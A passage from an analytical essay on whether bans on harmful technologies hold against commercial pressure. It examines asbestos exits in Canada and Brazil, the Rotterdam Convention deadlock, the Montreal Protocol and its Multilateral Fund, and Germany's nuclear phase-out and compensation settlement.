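Canada could not expect to sell much asbestos to France even if it won its WTO challenge to the French ban. The International Ban Asbestos Secretariat, a campaign group, argued in an analysis that Canada's real aim was to keep Asian customers from asking why they should buy a product that Europe was banning. The Canadian government's reaction to the ruling fits that reading. According to edie's *WTO upholds French asbestos ban*, the natural resources minister said that Canada achieved the same protection at home through controlled use, an argument Canada was also making to buyers elsewhere.

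France's ban counts as a restriction that held because it survived a formal challenge by a government with a large interest in ending it. But we can learn little from it about technologies that are hard to replace, because French builders could already buy other fibers.

### How Canada gave up the trade

Quebec's mines were the world's leading source of asbestos for much of the twentieth century. At their peak in 1973, Canadian mines produced about 1.7 million tons, nearly all for export. From the 1980s, the federal and Quebec governments helped fund an institute that promoted controlled use of asbestos abroad. By 2010, output had fallen to about 100,000 tons.

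In June 2011 Canada was still among the countries that blocked an international listing of chrysotile as hazardous (Insurance Journal, 2011). Its last two asbestos mines stopped production later that year. In June 2012 Quebec's government offered a C$58 million loan to reopen one of them, the Jeffrey mine in the town of Asbestos. The opposition Parti Québécois promised to cancel the loan and won the election that September.

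Ten days after the election, the federal government announced it would no longer oppose the listing and promised up to C$50 million to help the mining region find other work. Christian Paradis, the minister who made the announcement, represented part of the region in Parliament and had long defended the industry. He said the incoming Quebec government's decision had left the mines without a future.

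Canada's ban on asbestos came into force on December 30, 2018, seven years after the country's mines stopped operating. It gives the chlorine industry until the end of 2029 to stop using asbestos, and it does not cover the huge heaps of waste at the old mines, from which companies hope to extract magnesium. Nobody has seriously tried to lift the ban, and no mining company still has much reason to try, so the ban has not yet shown that it can hold despite commercial demand, the test used for the other cases.

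Canada banned asbestos after its producers had declined, so the ban cannot have caused the decline. Bans in other countries helped cause it by closing much of the European market. Quebec's mines also faced competition from cheaper producers, so it is hard to say how much each factor contributed. Still, exporters can evidently lose their business, and much of their influence at home, because of laws passed in other countries.

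### A ban that came first in Brazil

In November 2017, Brazil's Supreme Federal Court ruled that a 1995 federal law allowing controlled use of chrysotile was unconstitutional. At the time, the construction materials company Eternit owned a working mine at Minaçu, in the state of Goiás. Legal delays kept the mine open through 2018, when it produced an estimated 110,000 tons. USGS (2020), the U.S. Geological Survey's annual summary, put output in 2019 at about 15,000 tons and reported that Eternit had asked the court to let it restart mining for export only.

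Without waiting for the court, the state of Goiás passed a law in July 2019 allowing companies to mine and process chrysotile as long as they exported all of it. Production recovered to about 71,000 tons in 2020. In August 2021 a federal court in Uruaçu ordered the company to stop immediately, according to USGS (2022), but mining continued. By 2023 output was about 189,000 tons, well above the 2018 figure.

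Brazil had stopped using new asbestos but was exporting more of it. The American chlorine industry, one of the smaller customers, bought all of its imported asbestos from Brazil in 2021 and 2022, the last two years it imported any.

In February 2023 the Supreme Federal Court upheld its 2017 ruling. Goiás responded in August 2024 with another law, which gave the mine five years to close. That period would begin only once the company and the state agreed on a closure plan, and Flanagan notes that they had not done so by September 30, 2025. *Amianto e STF* (Kazan-Allen, 2026) describes a long series of postponements in the court case over the export law.

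On September 18, 2026, the court finally struck down that law, which had kept the Minaçu mine running (Malheiros, *STF decide pelo fim do amianto no Brasil*, 2026). All the judges agreed that it was unconstitutional. Some wanted to delay the effect of the decision but did not get the eight votes they needed (Levi, *STF anula lei de Goiás que autorizava extração de amianto crisotila*, 2026). The ruling ends extraction and export (DOL, *STF determina fim da extração de amianto no Brasil e proíbe exportação*, 2026). Earlier rulings and court orders did not stop the mine for long, so this ruling should count as a restriction that held only if the mine stays closed.

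Brazil gives better evidence than Canada that a ban can cause a producer's decline. Output fell by almost 90 percent in the year the ruling took effect, then recovered when the state government let the company, Eternit, export, while the ore, the mine and the foreign customers stayed the same. The recovery also supports part of the case for demand pull. A company that loses its home market but still has customers abroad has reason to look for a government that will let it export, and Eternit found one in the state where its mine employed people.

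### How much asbestos the world still uses

The U.S. Geological Survey's figures for the four remaining large producers are below. The 2023 figures come from USGS (2025) and the later ones from Flanagan.

| Country | 2023 (tons) | 2024 (tons) | 2025, estimated (tons) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Russia | 600,000 | 306,900 | 310,000 |
| Kazakhstan | 255,000 | 225,700 | 250,000 |
| China | 200,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
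| Brazil | 189,000 | 166,890 | 150,000 |
| **World** | **1,240,000** | **949,000** | **960,000** |

The sudden halving of Russia's reported output is probably an error. In *A Peek behind Russia's Asbestos Curtain*, Kazan-Allen (2026) quotes an unnamed informed source who called the lower world totals "a bit of a mirage" and said that newer data showed Russia producing at typical levels. Kazan-Allen campaigns against asbestos, so she had no obvious reason to play down a real fall. If Russia produced about 600,000 tons in 2025, the world total was about 1.25 million tons.

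The correction makes the estimated decline in world consumption smaller. Flanagan estimates that consumption fell by nearly 55 percent between 2000 and 2025, from about 2 million tons to 930,000. If production was 1.25 million tons and stocks did not change much, the fall was less than 40 percent, and most of it happened before 2015. The previous year's summary put consumption at between 1.1 million and 1.4 million tons in every year from 2015 through 2024.

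Asbestos output has fallen by about three-quarters since its peak in the late 1970s, when mines produced nearly 5 million tons a year.

Some of the remaining use has moved to countries that once used little asbestos. India mines almost none but has become the largest importer. In most recent years it has bought between 300,000 and 500,000 tons, mainly for cement roofing, compared with total use of about 100,000 tons in 1980. That increase is much smaller than the fall in annual world output, which exceeds 3.5 million tons. Use has also grown in Indonesia and several other Asian countries, but by less than in India.

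Most of the asbestos that Europeans and Americans stopped using was therefore not used elsewhere. Asian countries used more asbestos partly because they were putting up far more buildings, and they would have bought more asbestos roofing even without the European bans. The bans may have added to the increase by leaving producers with spare asbestos to sell cheaply.

Leakage is a bigger problem when a country closes a mine than when it stops using asbestos. Flanagan describes the world's asbestos resources as more than adequate for foreseeable demand, so other producers can replace the output of a mine that closes. When Brazil's output fell by about 95,000 tons in 2019, the estimate for Russia rose by 40,000 tons. That may be a coincidence, since later revisions to the Russian figures have been larger than the rise. But if the mine at Minaçu closes for good, its customers will probably buy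 from Russia and Kazakhstan unless their own governments ban asbestos.

The trade is also small in dollar value. Importers paid between $480 and $500 a ton for Russian asbestos from 2022 to 2025, according to Kazan-Allen's article. At that price, the world's annual output would sell for about $600 million. The companies that turn it into roofing earn more, but an industry this size would have little influence in a large, varied economy, though it has much more in a mining town or in a country that mines a large share of the world's supply.

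### The Rotterdam Convention

The Rotterdam Convention, a treaty in force since 2004, requires exporters of a listed chemical to respect each country's decision on whether to accept it and to tell importers about its dangers. Listing does not ban a chemical. In the draft minutes of the latest meeting (Rotterdam Convention, 2025), one representative cites a study that found no conclusive evidence that listing some pesticides had affected their price or trade.

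Listing requires consensus, so any one of the 167 parties can prevent it. The parties accepted in 2006 that chrysotile met the criteria, but by 2025 they had failed to list it at ten meetings in a row.

The objecting countries have changed over time. In 2011 they included Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam. Canada, a rich and influential opponent, had stopped objecting by 2013, but the listing was still blocked. The Irish Times' *Alarm as some nations block move on asbestos* names seven countries accused of blocking it that year, including Russia, India and Zimbabwe. Four countries objected in 2015 (Larson, 2015, *Russia helps block export restriction on asbestos*). In 2017 seven objected, including Belarus and Syria, according to NTUC Phl's *Asbestos blocked for 6th time from hazardous substances list*.

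At the most recent debate, on May 7, 2025, the EU and 33 countries supported listing chrysotile. *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights* (Allan, Dubrova and colleagues, 2025) records the objections. Russia and Kyrgyzstan said there was no evidence that chrysotile was harmful, and Kazakhstan said there was not enough. Belarus, India, Laos and Kyrgyzstan said chrysotile was important to their economies. Zimbabwe wanted to wait for new evidence. Brazil supported listing, even though its mine was still exporting.

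Producers fight hard against listing chrysotile, even though they could still sell it if it were listed. Some unions and the aid group Solidar Suisse told the meeting that the industry uses the failure to list chrysotile as evidence that it is safe to use, and to avoid health labels. If they are right, producers are mainly protecting the argument for controlled use, which Canada lost at the WTO but which still matters to buyers in Asia.

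Both sides have tried to change the procedure. In 2023 supporters of listing proposed a new annex for chemicals whose listing a few countries had blocked, with rules that would apply only to countries that ratified it. Amending the treaty takes a three-fourths majority, which the proposal narrowly missed, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). In 2025 Kazakhstan proposed letting the parties drop an item from the agenda after three meetings without agreement. This could have ended the debate on chrysotile, but Kazakhstan later withdrew the proposal.

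Long deadlocks sometimes end. In 2025, the parties listed one form of the pesticide fenthion, ten years after agreeing that it met the criteria. A few countries had objected because they had no other way to control a bird that destroys crops, and one observer thought that technical help with alternatives had changed their minds. Similar help might persuade India or Laos, which buy asbestos for building materials, but it would do less for Russia and Kazakhstan, which earn money by mining it. The parties will next consider chrysotile at a meeting in Panama City, scheduled for April 19 to 30, 2027 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

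## Ozone-depleting chemicals and payment for compliance

Members of the Rotterdam Convention have been unable to agree even to list chrysotile as hazardous. Members of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, by contrast, agreed to stop making a family of profitable chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's UN office, says they have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. Richer members pay poorer ones for the extra cost of switching.

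### What CFCs did

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. A General Motors laboratory developed them as refrigerants in the late 1920s to replace more dangerous ones such as ammonia. CFCs were nonflammable and nontoxic, and they cost little to make. Manufacturers later used them to propel aerosol sprays, make insulating foam and clean electronic parts.

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997) describes CFCs as a billion-dollar-a-year product. DuPont, which sold them as Freon, had almost a quarter of the world's production capacity in the mid-1970s and more than half of America's. In 1975 a DuPont spokesman said that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. But most of those industries did not depend on CFCs in particular, since people would still buy refrigerators that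 used a different gas.

CFCs are so stable that they survive for decades in the air. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still there. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes one of the three oxygen atoms in an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. It then loses that atom to a loose oxygen atom and can react with more ozone, so a single chlorine atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it can cause skin cancer and damage crops.

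### From spray cans to a full phase-out

DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, and asked the government to wait two or three years for the results. Its customer Johnson Wax moved faster, announcing in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and other companies followed. The United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978. Most European governments rejected that approach, so European producers could keep selling CFCs for spray cans. American producers had more factories than they needed, faced low prices, and lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market.

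In 1980 EPA proposed extending the limits to other uses. DuPont helped set up an industry group to oppose this, but the proposal was already losing support. New scientific reports lowered the expected ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent, and the Reagan administration had little interest in more regulation. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) reports that DuPont had spent about $70 million on research into substitutes in the late 1970s. The company now stopped funding that work.

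In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole in the ozone layer was appearing over Antarctica each spring. No model had predicted such a large or rapid loss. Scientists were still arguing about the cause in September 1987, when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by the end of the century. Soon afterward, instruments on research aircraft detected chlorine monoxide in the hole, strong evidence that chlorine was destroying the ozone. In March 1988 an international panel reported that the northern hemisphere had already lost 1.7 to 3 percent of its ozone, and up to 6 percent in winter. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed in London to end CFC production by 2000, and two years later they moved the date for richer countries to 1996.

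In 1995, just before that deadline, two Republicans in the House of Representatives introduced bills against the American ban. Tom DeLay, the third-ranking Republican in the House, proposed repealing it, and John Doolittle proposed delaying it. Neither bill became law. By then the largest producers were selling substitutes and had little reason to want the ban lifted.

### Why DuPont changed sides

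DuPont changed its position in September 1986, when it came out in favor of a worldwide limit on CFC emissions. In March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

The company has always said that it followed the science. In testimony to Congress in 2007, DuPont attributed the 1988 decision to the international panel's report, and the timing supports this. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman wrote to senators that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", a statement quoted in *Du Pont*, Greenpeace's hostile history of the company. Later that month, less than a week after the panel reported, senior managers accepted their own scientists' advice to end production.

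The science explains DuPont's first step less well. In its 1986 statement, DuPont said that current emissions posed no immediate danger and that answering the main scientific questions could take decades. But CFC production was growing again and had returned to its mid-1970s level, and all the models predicted significant ozone loss if emissions reached three to five times their then-current level. This was a reason to limit growth, which was all DuPont asked for at the time.

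Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on profit. The two most common CFCs were earning DuPont little by the 1980s. The company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large firms had the skill and money to make them. Customers would not pay such prices while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. DuPont came close to saying this in its 1986 statement that substitutes could be on sale in about five years if someone provided "the necessary incentives". Limits on supply could also raise the price of the remaining CFCs. A DuPont manager quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* said that companies in this industry make money "at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

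However, much of this was also true in 1980, when DuPont had identified several substitutes and was fighting regulation. By 1986 the company also had to worry about strict rules that applied only in the United States. EPA officials said that only an immediate cut of 85 percent would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. The environmental manager of DuPont's Freon division and the director of the industry group both thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. DuPont had lost sales to European producers after the aerosol ban, and it supported the treaty only after American officials assured it that those producers would gain no advantage. It also wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while EPA wanted ten.

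The threat of American rules, which the ozone hole had made credible, therefore best explains why DuPont changed its position in 1986. The prospect of selling substitutes made a worldwide limit much easier to accept. It also made the 1988 decision less of a sacrifice, since DuPont had restarted its research on substitutes in 1986.

DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Electronics firms switched to cleaning with water or found ways to avoid cleaning altogether, so DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs. It also set an end date for the most widely used of the HCFCs, substitutes that damage ozone less than CFCs do.

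DuPont's first move split a previously united industry. After the treaty was signed, producers raced to develop substitutes, and DuPont alone spent more than $75 million on them in 1988 and 1989. In *The Green Spiral*, Kelsey (2014) argues that each round of limits led producers to invest in substitutes, which gave them a reason to accept stricter limits in the next round. British producers invested earlier than French producers, and the British government also came to favor strict limits earlier than the French government. Large American refiners had similarly begun to defend the limits on lead once they had paid for new equipment.

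### How the treaty works

The amended *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lowers the limits in steps. Richer countries had to hold their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from 1989, cut it to 25 percent of that level by 1994, and end it by 1996. The limits cover both production and consumption, which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports. A country therefore cannot end its own use of CFCs while making more for export, as Brazil did with asbestos. The main exception let producers in richer countries supply developing ones until 2010.

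Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main CFCs and halons per person could follow the London timetable ten years late, so they had until 2010 to stop. The delay gave them time to grow and meant that companies elsewhere would test the substitutes first.

The treaty penalized countries that stayed out. Members had to stop buying CFCs from nonmembers in 1990 and stop selling to them in 1993. They also had to draw up a list of products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators, and stop importing those from nonmembers. A country that refused to join would lose most of its foreign suppliers and customers, unless it could show that it was obeying the limits anyway. Because the largest producers had joined, companies had little to gain from moving a factory to a nonmember country.

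After a deadline, members can allow some production to continue for uses they agree are essential, but a company cannot exempt itself by declaring that it has no alternative. For CFCs, the main essential use was asthma inhalers. The rules for HCFCs are similar. Developing countries must end most use by 2030, but for the next ten years they may use an average of 2.5 percent of their earlier level for a few purposes, such as servicing old air conditioners and treating burns.

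Members review the limits at least every four years with the help of expert panels. If they try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the timetable for a chemical already covered, as long as it includes majorities of both the developing and the richer countries voting. The decision binds all members, so a few countries could not have blocked stricter limits on CFCs the way Russia and Kazakhstan have blocked the listing of chrysotile. Adding a new chemical is harder because it requires an amendment that countries must ratify.

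### What the Multilateral Fund pays for

In 1990 developing countries pointed out that richer ones used more than 80 percent of the world's CFCs and had caused the problem. But developing countries' use was growing quickly, so the treaty might have failed without them. The London meeting created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of obeying the treaty. Richer countries contribute according to the formula the UN uses to divide its budget. The committee that runs the Fund has equal numbers of members from richer and developing countries.

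The treaty says that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on this money and on access to technology. If a developing country reports that it cannot meet a limit because it has received too little help, the other members cannot start proceedings against it until they have met to decide what to do. In most of the other cases, by contrast, governments offered compensation to make a restriction easier to accept, or courts ordered it afterward, as they did over Germany's nuclear exit.

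Suppose a factory that makes 50,000 refrigerators a year, with a kilogram of CFCs in each, converts to a substitute that costs $5 a kilogram instead of $1.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---:|
| New equipment | $500,000 |
| Less the part that only adds capacity | −$200,000 |
| Extra cost of chemicals in the first year | $200,000 |
| **Grant** | **$500,000** |

The factory pays for the added capacity itself because the treaty does not require it. The grant is $10 for each kilogram of CFCs the factory used in a year. Once the grant ends, the substitute adds $4 to the cost of each refrigerator, or 2 percent of the price if the refrigerator sells for $200. This running cost is small, but the owner might struggle to raise $300,000 for equipment that brings in no new customers.

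By the end of 2025 the Multilateral Fund had approved $4.49 billion and paid out $3.90 billion, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. The Fund had helped eliminate about 510,000 tons of production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by how much each chemical damages ozone. It had therefore approved about $8.80 per kilogram eliminated. The cost for ozone-depleting chemicals alone is somewhat lower, because some of the money went to reducing hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), later substitutes that do not deplete ozone but warm the climate.

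The Fund also pays to close chemical plants. In 2013 it agreed to give China $95 million over four years for the first stage of ending HCFC production, and to check China's progress before releasing more. ACHR News' *April 25, 2013* (2013) reports that China made 92 percent of developing countries' HCFCs. China also agreed to retire idle plants, which its companies could otherwise have restarted.

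### The illegal CFC-11

By 2010 countries were reporting that they had ended CFC production. Old foam and cooling equipment still leaked CFC-11, one of the most common CFCs, but the amount in the air should have been falling faster each year. In 2018 scientists announced that the decline had slowed since about 2013, apparently because someone was making CFC-11 again.

The first evidence came from instruments at remote sites around the world, run by the U.S. National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and an international research network. These could show that global emissions had risen, but not exactly where. Two stations downwind of China, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, detected stronger pulses of CFC-11. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* describes how scientists used weather data to simulate the pollution's path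 to the stations. The increase came mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions of an ingredient of CFC-11 and of a chemical usually made alongside it also rose there, which suggested new production and not just leaks from old foam.

Campaigners at the Environmental Investigation Agency reached a similar conclusion on the ground. Their investigators found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by Chinese foam makers in 2018, according to the group's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. The Chinese government then cracked down, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*. The estimates below come from NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021).

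| CFC-11 emissions (tons a year) | World | Eastern China |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 | 7,200 |
| Peak years, from 2014 | 70,000 | 15,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 | 5,000 |

Eastern China accounted for about 60 percent of the global fall in CFC-11 emissions, give or take 30 percentage points. Scientists could not locate the rest because no monitoring station was close enough. Foam made with the illegal CFC-11 will keep leaking it for years, but NOAA expects limited damage to the ozone layer if production has stopped.

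The ban held in the sense that China enforced it once the violation became public. But the treaty relies on countries to report their own production, and the violation had not appeared in those reports. Scientists detected it partly because two monitoring stations happened to be in the right place. In 2026 the Fund set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects in regional air monitoring, but when members met in Kigali that November, they could not agree on arrangements for countries that might host new stations. They also discussed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas whose measured emissions are higher than countries report, but only encouraged one another to share data.

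### Payment or cheap substitutes?

Richer countries paid into the Fund and received no money from it, yet they stopped making CFCs for almost all of their own uses by 1996. For them, it was enough that switching to substitutes cost society little and that the largest producers expected to profit from selling the substitutes. The substitutes cost more than CFCs, so hardly anyone bought them before the treaty, but they added little to the price of a refrigerator or an air conditioner.

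Payment probably did more to bring developing countries into the treaty. They had asked for it, and the London agreement depended on it. But they also faced the trade limits and had ten extra years to comply, so nobody can say how many would have joined without payment.

The Fund could afford to pay because replacing CFCs cost so little. It has spent about $110 million a year on average across 144 countries. If the cost per kilogram had been ten times higher, the same work would have required about $39 billion, and donors might well have refused. They are already reluctant to pay for the current work on HCFCs and HFCs. An expert panel estimated that the Fund would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 through 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November members settled on $695 million, only $360 million of it new money. The Ozone Secretariat calls this adequate, and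 its *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all members have met their first targets for reducing HFCs.

The illegal production of CFC-11 also shows a limit of paying for compliance. The Fund can pay a government to close known factories, and the government then has a reason to enforce the rules to protect future grants. An unregistered producer has no grant to lose, so it will go on making CFC-11 as long as foam makers want to buy it and the producer is unlikely to be caught.

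## Germany's nuclear exit

Germany closed its last three nuclear reactors on April 15, 2023. At the start of 2011 it had 17, which supplied about a quarter of its electricity. The law that closed them has survived lawsuits from the country's largest power companies, an energy crisis and a chancellor who thinks it was a mistake. Germany's exit is a harder test of demand pull than the earlier cases. Refiners and refrigerator makers could switch to substitutes that cost slightly more, but Germany shut down working plants that produced electricity more cheaply than most of what replaced it.

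### What the reactors were worth

Nuclear reactors are expensive to build but cheap to run. German companies opened their first nuclear power stations in the 1960s and their last reactor in 1989, so by 2011 they had paid off most of the construction. *Studies in Empirical Policy Evaluation* (Jarvis, 2020) puts the continuing cost of such plants at roughly €30 per megawatt-hour (MWh), which is about four months of a household's electricity use. The wholesale price averaged about €39 per MWh from 2011 to 2019, leaving a margin of about €9. A large reactor generates about 10 million MWh a year, so it would have earned its owner around €90 million annually. Running it for another decade or more would also have required about €500 million of refurbishment.

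In *Impacts of German Nuclear Phase-Out*, Keppler estimated the loss from closing all 17 reactors, which could still have generated about 1.8 billion MWh. Producing that electricity in the reactors would have cost €30.2 billion, including refurbishment, compared with €75.8 billion from other sources. Keppler also counted €12.6 billion that customers would lose through higher prices, for a total of €58 billion. Most of that €12.6 billion would go to other electricity producers, however, so on these figures the loss to society is closer to €46 billion. The estimate excludes air pollution and the risk of accidents.

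The case for building new reactors is much weaker. *Can nuclear energy contribute to the energy transition?* (2024) argues that they would probably be too expensive for Germany. Solar and wind power are already the cheapest sources, and as they expand, other plants will run for fewer hours. That favors plants that are cheap to build, such as gas turbines, over reactors, which must run almost constantly to recover their cost. But this argument hardly applies to reactors whose owners have already paid for them, and the value Germany gave up was in its existing plants.

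### The quotas of 2002

Germans were protesting at the sites of planned nuclear plants by the 1970s, and opposition to nuclear power was one of the founding causes of the Green party. In 1986 the Chernobyl disaster spread radioactive fallout over much of the country. In 1998 the Greens entered the national government for the first time, as the junior partner of the Social Democrats.

The new government negotiated the exit with the power companies in 2000 and 2001, and parliament put the agreement into law in 2002. The law banned new reactors and gave each existing plant a quota for the total electricity it could generate from January 1, 2000. The negotiators based the quotas on a working life of about 32 years. A plant had to close once it had used up its quota, but companies could transfer quotas from older plants to newer ones.

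A reactor with a quota of 200 million MWh that generated 10 million a year could run for 20 years, or longer if it stood idle for part of that time. If its owner closed an older plant with 30 million MWh left in its quota, the newer reactor could use that too and run for 23 years. The law therefore set no closing date, although people expected the last reactor to close in about 2022.

The quotas were a form of compensation. Companies gave up the freedom to run their plants indefinitely, and in exchange they received a fixed amount of output that they could count on producing. RWE, one of the four companies that ran the reactors, even received a quota for Mülheim-Kärlich, a plant that was not operating. In return, it dropped its application for a permit to run the plant and a claim for damages against the state of Rhineland-Palatinate.

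This bargain lasted eight years. In 2009 Chancellor Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats formed a coalition with the pro-business Free Democrats, who also wanted to keep the reactors open longer. In late 2010 parliament gave the plants enough extra quota to run for an average of 12 more years, which would have kept the newest ones open into the 2030s. The government also introduced a tax on nuclear fuel so that the state would share in the profits. The first serious attempt to loosen the 2002 law had succeeded, even though the companies had agreed to the law and it had compensated them in advance.

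### The reversal after Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan, and three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant melted down. Within days Merkel's government suspended the extension and took Germany's older reactors offline. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020, early version) reports that about 250,000 people joined protests against nuclear power in the following days and weeks. That summer parliament canceled the extra quotas and, for the first time, set a closing date for each reactor.

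| Closed | Reactors | Still running |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2011 | 8 | 9 |
| 2015 | 1 | 8 |
| 2017 | 1 | 7 |
| 2019 | 1 | 6 |
| December 2021 | 3 | 3 |
| April 2023 | 3 | 0 |

Unlike the limits on lead and CFCs, this restriction did not depend on growing evidence of harm, because the accident revealed no new danger in German reactors. But it made the public less willing to accept the risk. In response, the Christian Democrats, who had been the industry's main allies in parliament, wrote the law against it. The Social Democrats and the Greens already wanted an exit, so the companies had no large party left to turn to. In a 2015 survey, 81 percent of Germans supported the phase-out.

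The companies opposed the new law, but Jarvis gives two reasons they may have fought it less hard than they could have. They would have had to pay the fuel tax to keep the reactors running, and they also owned coal and gas plants, which earned more once the reactors closed. Jarvis estimates that nuclear plants made almost the same total profit with the phase-out as they would have without it, because their owners avoided refurbishment costs.

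If that estimate is right, the exit hurt the owners much less than it hurt the country. A ban on CFCs or leaded gasoline could hurt a manufacturer badly while doing society little harm, but in Germany most of the harm fell on people who bought electricity or breathed the smoke from coal plants. Few of them could trace their losses to the exit. However, the companies could not have known in 2011 how low electricity prices would fall, and at the prices they expected, they had a lot to lose.

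### The ruling of 2016

E.ON, RWE and Sweden's state-owned Vattenfall challenged the 2011 law in Germany's highest court. They objected to the faster timetable and to losing their quotas without payment, but did not ask the court to overturn the original decision to give up nuclear power. Press reports put the industry's claims at about €19 billion. Vattenfall also took Germany to an arbitration tribunal in Washington under a treaty that protects foreign investors in energy.

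In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the law. *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), the court's summary of its judgment, explains that closing the reactors was not an expropriation, for which the constitution requires compensation. An expropriation transfers property to the state or to somebody else, and nobody had acquired anything in this case. Parliament had limited how the owners could use their property, which it may do if it strikes a fair balance between their interests and the public's. The judges accepted that Fukushima had provided no new information about danger, but said parliament could still respond to it because decisions about a high-risk technology depend heavily on what risks the public will accept.

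The judges treated the companies' losses in three different ways:

- **The extra quotas of 2010.** Parliament could cancel these without payment, although they were worth about 12 years of output per plant. The companies had done nothing to earn them, and only a few months had passed since parliament granted them.
- **The quotas of 2002.** These had stronger protection because they were compensation for the original exit. Two companies could no longer use up theirs before the closing dates, so the government had to provide a remedy. Parliament could have avoided most of the problem by closing the plants in a different order.
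- **Wasted investments.** The government owed something for money that companies had spent on their plants because of the extension, but only between the vote on December 8, 2010 and the suspension on March 16, 2011.

In *E.ON welcomes ruling by Federal Constitutional Court on the 13th amendment*, a statement republished by Flux Energie, E.ON said it had invested several hundred million euros to extend the lives of its nuclear plants. It eventually received €42.5 million. RWE also welcomed the ruling in *German Federal Constitutional Court rules parts of 13th amendment* (2016), but acknowledged that it did not affect the phase-out.

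### The ruling of 2020 and the settlement

The court gave parliament until June 2018 to fix the law. Parliament passed a compensation law that year, which the government expected to cost up to €1 billion, but Vattenfall challenged it and won. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020), the law had never taken effect. It was to take effect once the European Commission either approved it or issued a binding statement that it did not need approval. The government had received only a letter from Commission staff with a non-binding opinion.

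The judges said the law would have been inadequate anyway. A company had to try to sell its unused quotas to competitors on reasonable terms before it could claim compensation. But it could not know in advance which terms would count as reasonable, so it had to accept a poor offer or risk getting nothing.

In March 2021 the government and the four companies settled. World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout* gives the amounts.

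| Company | Payment (millions of euros) | Reason |
|---|---:|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425 | Unused quotas |
| RWE | 880 | Mostly unused quotas |
| EnBW | 80 | Wasted investments |
| E.ON | 42.5 | Wasted investments |
| **Total** | **2,427.5** | |

The government paid €33.22 for each MWh of unused quota. At that rate, the payment to Vattenfall covered about 43 million MWh, or more than four years' output from a large reactor. The companies dropped all their lawsuits, including the case in Washington, and the closing dates stayed the same.

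The total was about an eighth of the reported claims. According to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros*, Jochen Flasbarth, a senior official in the environment ministry, attributed the low sum to the companies' shift toward renewable energy. The 2016 ruling probably mattered more, because it had already excluded compensation for the 2010 quotas, which were by far the largest loss.

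The environmental group BUND thought the companies had received far too much. Whether it was right depends on which electricity prices one uses. At the average price of the following years, a reactor with costs of €30 per MWh lost about €9 of profit on each MWh it did not sell. But just after the 2011 decision, buyers were paying about €60 per MWh for electricity to be delivered a year later, according to Keppler. At that price, the lost profit was about €30 per MWh, close to what the government paid.

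### The fuel tax and the waste fund

Commentators sometimes count two other payments between the state and the companies as part of the settlement. Merkel's government kept the tax on nuclear fuel even after it canceled the extension. In 2017 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament had lacked the power to create the tax, and the government refunded about €6.3 billion plus interest. The refund was more than twice the settlement, but it was not compensation for the exit, because the tax would have been just as unlawful if the reactors had stayed open.

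The same year, the companies paid about €24 billion into a state fund, and the state took over responsibility for storing their radioactive waste. The companies must still dismantle the plants and package the waste. Their payment included a premium of about 35 percent over the estimated cost, but if storage costs more than that, taxpayers will pay the difference. This counts as compensation in the sense that it relieved the companies of a liability, although the value of that relief will not be clear for decades.

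The Heinrich Böll Foundation, the Greens' political foundation, estimates in *The Clear Benefits of Phasing Out Nuclear Power* that storage will cost about €170 billion by 2100, and says the money set aside comes nowhere near covering it. The gap is smaller than it looks because the fund invests its money. If the fund spent nothing until 2100, it would need to earn about 2.4 percent a year to turn €24 billion into €170 billion. It will need a higher return because it has to spend much of the money sooner. If the foundation's estimate is right, the companies may have paid little to shed a large risk.

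### What payment can explain

The government agreed to the settlement ten years after the 2011 decision, when 11 of the 17 reactors had already closed. During that decade the companies were suing the government, and the first compensation law had not taken effect. The settlement money therefore cannot explain why parliament passed the phase-out law or why that law lasted through its first decade.

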